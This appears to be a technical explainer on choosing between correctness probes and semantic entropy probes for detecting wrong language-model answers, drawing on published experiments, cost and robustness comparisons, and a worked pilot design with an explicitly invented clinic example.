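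Automatic fact-checking falls between these cases. Han and colleagues estimate that checking LongFact claims costs about $6.60 per 1,000, two thirds of it for web searches. Labeling their largest training set, of 4,469 claims, would cost about $30. At the same assumed price for text, sampling ten extra answers of 500 tokens each costs half a cent, so the savings from using the probe would cover the cost of the labels after about 5,900 long answers.

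These calculations compare only costs. On short questions, probes save money but often have a lower AUROC than sampling, so an operator for whom a missed error is expensive may still prefer sampling.

Replacing the language model also means training a new probe and, if its target is semantic entropy, sampling again. Fact-checked text is easier to reuse, because a claim stays true or false whichever model processes it. Obeso and colleagues trained a detector on Mistral-Small-24B using labelled answers from Llama-3.1-8B. Its AUROC was within 0.02 of the score for a detector trained on Mistral's own answers. Training the detector also adjusted the language model, but the result suggests that one set of fact-checked labels could serve several models.

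## Choosing a target, or using both

A developer with a few hundred graded answers to questions like those the system will receive should normally train a correctness probe. Without graded answers, semantic entropy is the practical target. It may also be the better target when the questions will come from a new source and the model seldom gives the same wrong answer repeatedly. A developer who can make both kinds of label should train both probes, since fitting the second takes almost no extra work, and test them on a dataset that wasn't used to train either.

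### Are there graded answers?

A correctness probe can work with a few hundred labels, even though it has thousands of weights. Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, trained correctness probes on seven datasets of short-answer, yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. With Qwen3-8B, the average AUROC reached a useful level at about 128 to 256 graded answers and rose only modestly after that. If the model is accurate, the probe may need more graded answers, since few of them will be errors.

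A developer without graded answers can still use a correctness probe trained on public datasets. Srey and colleagues trained such probes on all seven datasets and applied them to single claims in long answers about cities, films and other topics. They compared these public-data probes with probes trained on 256 graded claims from biographies, and with methods that need no training, including semantic entropy from five samples. No approach was consistently best. The best public-data probes were among the strongest methods for Qwen3-8B, but the methods without training often did as well or better for Gemma and Llama, and some public-data probes were close to guessing on particular topics.

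The experiment did not include a semantic entropy probe, so it doesn't show which is the better stopgap. The case for semantic entropy is that it nearly tied with correctness on familiar data in Kossen and colleagues' experiments, and that a developer can make the labels from the system's own questions.

### How far will the questions change?

A new topic may do much less damage to a correctness probe than a new source of questions. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, separated the two. They took 500 questions from MedQA, a collection in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and paired each with a right and a wrong answer. Their probes read the hidden states of four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters and predicted whether the given answer was right. On held-out MedQA questions,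 the average AUROC was 0.775. These are the average losses when one thing changed:

| Change | Loss in AUROC |
|---|---|
| New medical specialties, same collection | 0.03 |
| Same collection, rewritten as patient questions, clinical notes or informal posts | 0.10 |
| Medical questions from MMLU | 0.12 |
| MedMCQA, from Indian medical entrance exams | 0.21 |

Rewriting 100 MedMCQA questions in the MedQA format did not help (0.559, against 0.561 before). Mishra and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from how the exam writers composed the wrong answers. If so, the loss may be smaller when a probe scores a model's own answers, which this experiment did not test.

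A correctness probe is a reasonable first choice for a new topic from the same source. For a new source, the best evidence favours semantic entropy by about 7 points on average, and Kossen and colleagues recommend it especially when the developer doesn't know what questions to expect. This evidence is only moderately strong, because it comes from one set of experiments on older models and no one has explained why a test by Suresh and colleagues conflicts with the results.

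A developer often has ungraded questions from the new source, such as a log of users' messages, and can sample answers to them to get semantic entropy labels. The developer can then train the semantic entropy probe on the new source, while the correctness probe still has to transfer from the old one. This should give semantic entropy another advantage, but the published comparisons don't measure it because they trained both probes on the same old questions.

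### How often is the model confidently wrong?

A developer can estimate how many errors semantic entropy would miss by sampling several answers to each of a set of graded questions and counting the wrong answers that the model repeats every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) did this in *Too Consistent to Detect*, with 15 samples per question on TriviaQA and SciQ, a set of science questions. Across Qwen and Llama models of 1 to 72 billion parameters, the number of these errors stayed level or rose slightly with size, while other errors became much rarer. Semantic entropy therefore misses a larger share of the errors in larger models.

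Tan and colleagues then built test sets in which every wrong answer was a consistent error. Full semantic-entropy sampling had an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54 on these sets, as expected. The correctness probes scored 0.75 to 0.86 when tested on the same dataset they were trained on, and 0.69 to 0.79 when tested on the other. They had been trained specifically on consistent errors, so a probe trained on an ordinary mixture may catch fewer.

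The sampling temperature affects the count. Suppose a model chooses between two one-token answers and picks the wrong one 90% of the time at temperature 1. All 15 samples will give the wrong answer 21% of the time at that temperature, but 83% of the time at temperature 0.5, which Tan and colleagues used. A developer choosing a target should sample at the temperature they will use to produce the entropy labels.

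The count also gives a quick estimate of the highest AUROC that semantic entropy can reach. If a share $c$ of the wrong answers have zero entropy, the AUROC can be at most $1 - c/2$, or 0.80 when $c$ is 40%. If a correctness probe already scores higher on the same questions, a probe trained to predict entropy is unlikely to match it.

Another model can help detect consistent errors. Only 9.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's consistent errors were also consistent errors for Llama-3.1-70B. Tan and colleagues therefore fed each answer to a different model, trained a correctness probe on that model's hidden states, and averaged its score with the original probe's, using a tuned weight. On the sets of consistent errors, this raised the average AUROC from 0.81 to 0.86 on familiar data and from 0.75 to 0.83 on the other dataset. The method requires one pass through the other model for every answer.

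### Where is sampling affordable?

If sampling takes too much compute even for the training questions, as it may when each answer involves pages of reasoning, the correctness probe is the only option. If there is enough compute to sample for the training questions but not for live ones, both targets are possible, and the choice depends on the answers to the earlier questions.

If sampling is practical for live questions too, it is usually the most accurate choice for short factual answers, though the gain can be small. Xiong and colleagues found that methods using several samples beat single-answer methods by at most 0.02 AUROC in more than 65% of their settings.

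A compromise is to run a probe on every question and sample extra answers only when its score falls between clearly safe and clearly risky. If that happens for 30% of questions, and ten extra answers take four times as much compute as a plain one, the average question takes 2.2 times the compute of a plain answer, compared with 5 times if every question is sampled. The experiments described here did not test this scheme, so its accuracy is unknown.

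### Combining the two probes

Xiong and colleagues also found that different methods' scores were only moderately correlated, which suggests each contains information the others lack. A simple combination of features from a single answer matched or beat the best existing methods.

Phillips and colleagues tested the idea on the two probes discussed here. Their combiner is a logistic regression with two inputs:

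$$r = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b_0 + b_1 u_{\text{ent}} + b_2 u_{\text{pc}})}}$$

Here $u_{\text{ent}}$ is the semantic entropy probe's score and $u_{\text{pc}}$ is the correctness probe's estimate that the answer is wrong. Suppose training gives $b_0 = -3$, $b_1 = 2$ and $b_2 = 4$. An answer with $u_{\text{ent}} = 0.1$ and $u_{\text{pc}} = 0.8$ then has a combined risk of 0.60, and one with 0.1 on both has a combined risk of 0.08. A confidently wrong answer can therefore still get a high combined risk if $u_{\text{pc}}$ is high.

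These are the AUROCs, averaged over the four models:

| Dataset | Semantic entropy probe | Correctness probe | Both probes | Full sampling | Full sampling and correctness probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.745 | 0.801 | 0.824 | 0.826 | 0.839 |
| BioASQ | 0.723 | 0.721 | 0.732 | 0.760 | 0.744 |
| MedicalQA | 0.610 | 0.659 | 0.662 | 0.702 | 0.691 |

Together, the two probes match full sampling on TriviaQA with a small fraction of the compute, but they fall 3 to 4 points short on the medical datasets.

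The combination beat the better single probe in only six of the twelve pairs of model and dataset. The other six were all four models on BioASQ, plus Gemma-3-4B and Ministral-8B on MedicalQA. Most of these shortfalls were under one point, but on BioASQ the combination scored 0.753 for Gemma and 0.774 for Ministral, while the semantic entropy probe alone scored 0.776 and 0.798. But a developer doesn't know in advance which probe will be better. Compared with always using the correctness probe, the combination scored higher in nine pairs, and by an average of 1.2 points over all twelve. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because each pair had only about 150 test questions.

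Phillips and colleagues note that they trained the combiner on the correctness probe's scores for the same questions they had used to train the probe, where its scores are unrealistically good. They call this a mild source of optimism, which a strong penalty on the weights reduces. The test questions were separate, so this flaw does not directly inflate the AUROCs in the table. It more likely makes the combiner rely too heavily on the correctness probe, which would lower the AUROCs.

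The results for Ministral on MedicalQA fit that explanation. Full sampling alone had an AUROC of 0.772 and the correctness probe had 0.569, but combining them gave only 0.628. A well-weighted combination should have stayed much closer to 0.772. To fix this, one can split the training questions into five parts, score each part with a probe trained on the other four, and fit the combiner to those scores. Replacing the logistic regression with a small neural network gave no consistent improvement.

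Combining the probes may also have a benefit that AUROC doesn't measure. Phillips and colleagues set thresholds for permitted error rates between 5% and 30%, then measured the gap between each permitted rate and the actual error rate among released answers. For Ministral on BioASQ, the average gap was 10.0 percentage points with the semantic entropy probe alone and 6.9 with both probes, although the semantic entropy probe alone had the higher AUROC. These figures are uncertain enough that their order could be due to chance, but a system that withholds answers should be evaluated on this gap as well as on AUROC.

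### Asking for another answer when the score is high

A system could also try again when a score indicates risk. Rakasi, Lalwani and colleagues (2026), in *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough*, tested this on code with three models of 1.3 to 3 billion parameters. They grouped sampled programs by their behavior when run, computed semantic entropy from the groups, and trained probes to predict whether it was high. When a finished program scored above a threshold, the model wrote another, up to five attempts. In a comparison version, the model kept trying until a program passed the tests.

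The table shows the share of problems solved on two benchmarks, HumanEval and the harder BigCodeBench:

| Model | Benchmark | One greedy attempt | Retry guided by probe | Retry guided by tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | HumanEval | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | HumanEval | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | HumanEval | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | BigCodeBench | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.37 |
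| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | BigCodeBench | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | BigCodeBench | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.38 |

Retrying under the probe's guidance made results worse in five of six cases and took 2.5 to 4.6 times as long. Rakasi and colleagues conclude that weak uncertainty signals can do harm, but the numbers are small for that conclusion. On the 31 HumanEval problems, the three models lost one, one and three problems. On the 155 BigCodeBench problems, two models lost five and six, and the other gained nine. The results show no dependable benefit, which is reason enough not to use the method. Test-guided retrying had a built-in advantage because it stops when a program passes the tests, and success was measured by passing the tests.

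The target probably explains part of the failure. All of a model's programs for one problem share the same entropy label, so the probe was not trained to rank one above another. A correctness probe that reads the finished program could learn to tell them apart, but Rakasi and colleagues did not test one. They suggest using uncertainty scores that take little compute to decide when to run tests. Semantic entropy suits that use better because the decision concerns the problem as a whole.

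### A pilot to settle the choice

Published averages are a poor guide to any particular model, so a developer who is still undecided should run a small comparison:

1. Collect about 800 questions from the available source and about 400 from a different one that resembles future use.
2. For every question, save the hidden states of one greedy answer, grade that answer, and sample ten more to compute semantic entropy. Check about 100 of the grades by hand.
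3. Train both probes on the same 600 questions from the first source, choosing each probe's layer and penalty by cross-validation within them. Fit the combiner to scores from probes that had not trained on the questions concerned.
4. Compute the AUROC for detecting wrong answers on the remaining 200 familiar questions and on the 400 from the other source. Include full sampling, since the samples already exist.
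5. Compare the probes with a paired bootstrap.

A paired bootstrap resamples the test set many times, scores both probes on each resample, and records the difference, which removes much of the random variation the two scores share. After 1,000 resamples, the middle 95% of the differences form the 95% confidence interval. If the data include several answers to the same question, those answers should be resampled as a group, as in the medical experiments of Mishra and colleagues.

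Standard deviations from earlier tests imply that, with 150 test questions, the difference between two probes has a standard deviation of about 4 points, assuming a correlation of 0.5 between their errors. About 380 questions would then give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 7 points, roughly the lead that Kossen and colleagues found on unseen datasets. Detecting a 3-point difference with the same probability would take about 2,100. A pilot of this size can therefore detect a large difference on unseen datasets, but probably not the small one on familiar data. If the interval for the difference includes zero, the developer can reasonably choose the target with the cheaper labels, or use both probes.

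### An imaginary clinic

Suppose a clinic has 800 questions whose answers its doctors have graded, 200 from each of four specialties. It wants to add kidney medicine, for which it has 2,000 ungraded questions from patients. All the clinic's results below are also invented.

The clinic has enough graded answers to train a correctness probe. Its model got 200 of them wrong, and for 60 of those all ten samples repeated the error, so $c$ is 30%. That gives semantic entropy a limit of 0.85, so it remains an option. The clinic can sample repeatedly for training, but not while patients wait.

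Training on three specialties, testing on the fourth, and rotating through all four simulates the change of specialty without any new grading. The correctness probe averages 0.76 and the semantic entropy probe 0.73, with an interval for the difference from about −0.5 to 6.5 points. These results lean towards correctness as the target. However, doctors wrote the old questions and patients wrote the new ones, so the real change is larger than the simulated one.

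The clinic therefore samples answers to the 2,000 kidney questions, adds their entropy labels to the semantic entropy probe's training set, and has its doctors grade 200 further kidney answers as a test set. The correctness probe now scores 0.70, the semantic entropy probe 0.74 and the combination 0.77. The combination leads the correctness probe by 7 points, with an interval of 2 to 12 points, so the clinic adopts the combination. It can later add the 200 graded answers to the training set, but it will then need new graded answers for testing.

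The clinic must also choose a threshold, and it should not assume that a score of 0.05 means a 5% chance of error. In Mishra and colleagues' experiments, the probes' probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by an average of 0.34, and by 0.14 after a standard correction. Suppose the clinic picks a threshold in advance that releases 100 of the 200 test answers, and 5 of those are wrong. The true error rate among released answers could still be from about 2% to 11%. If the clinic has promised patients an error rate below 5%, it would have to grade more answers first and keep a doctor checking what the system releases in the meantime.
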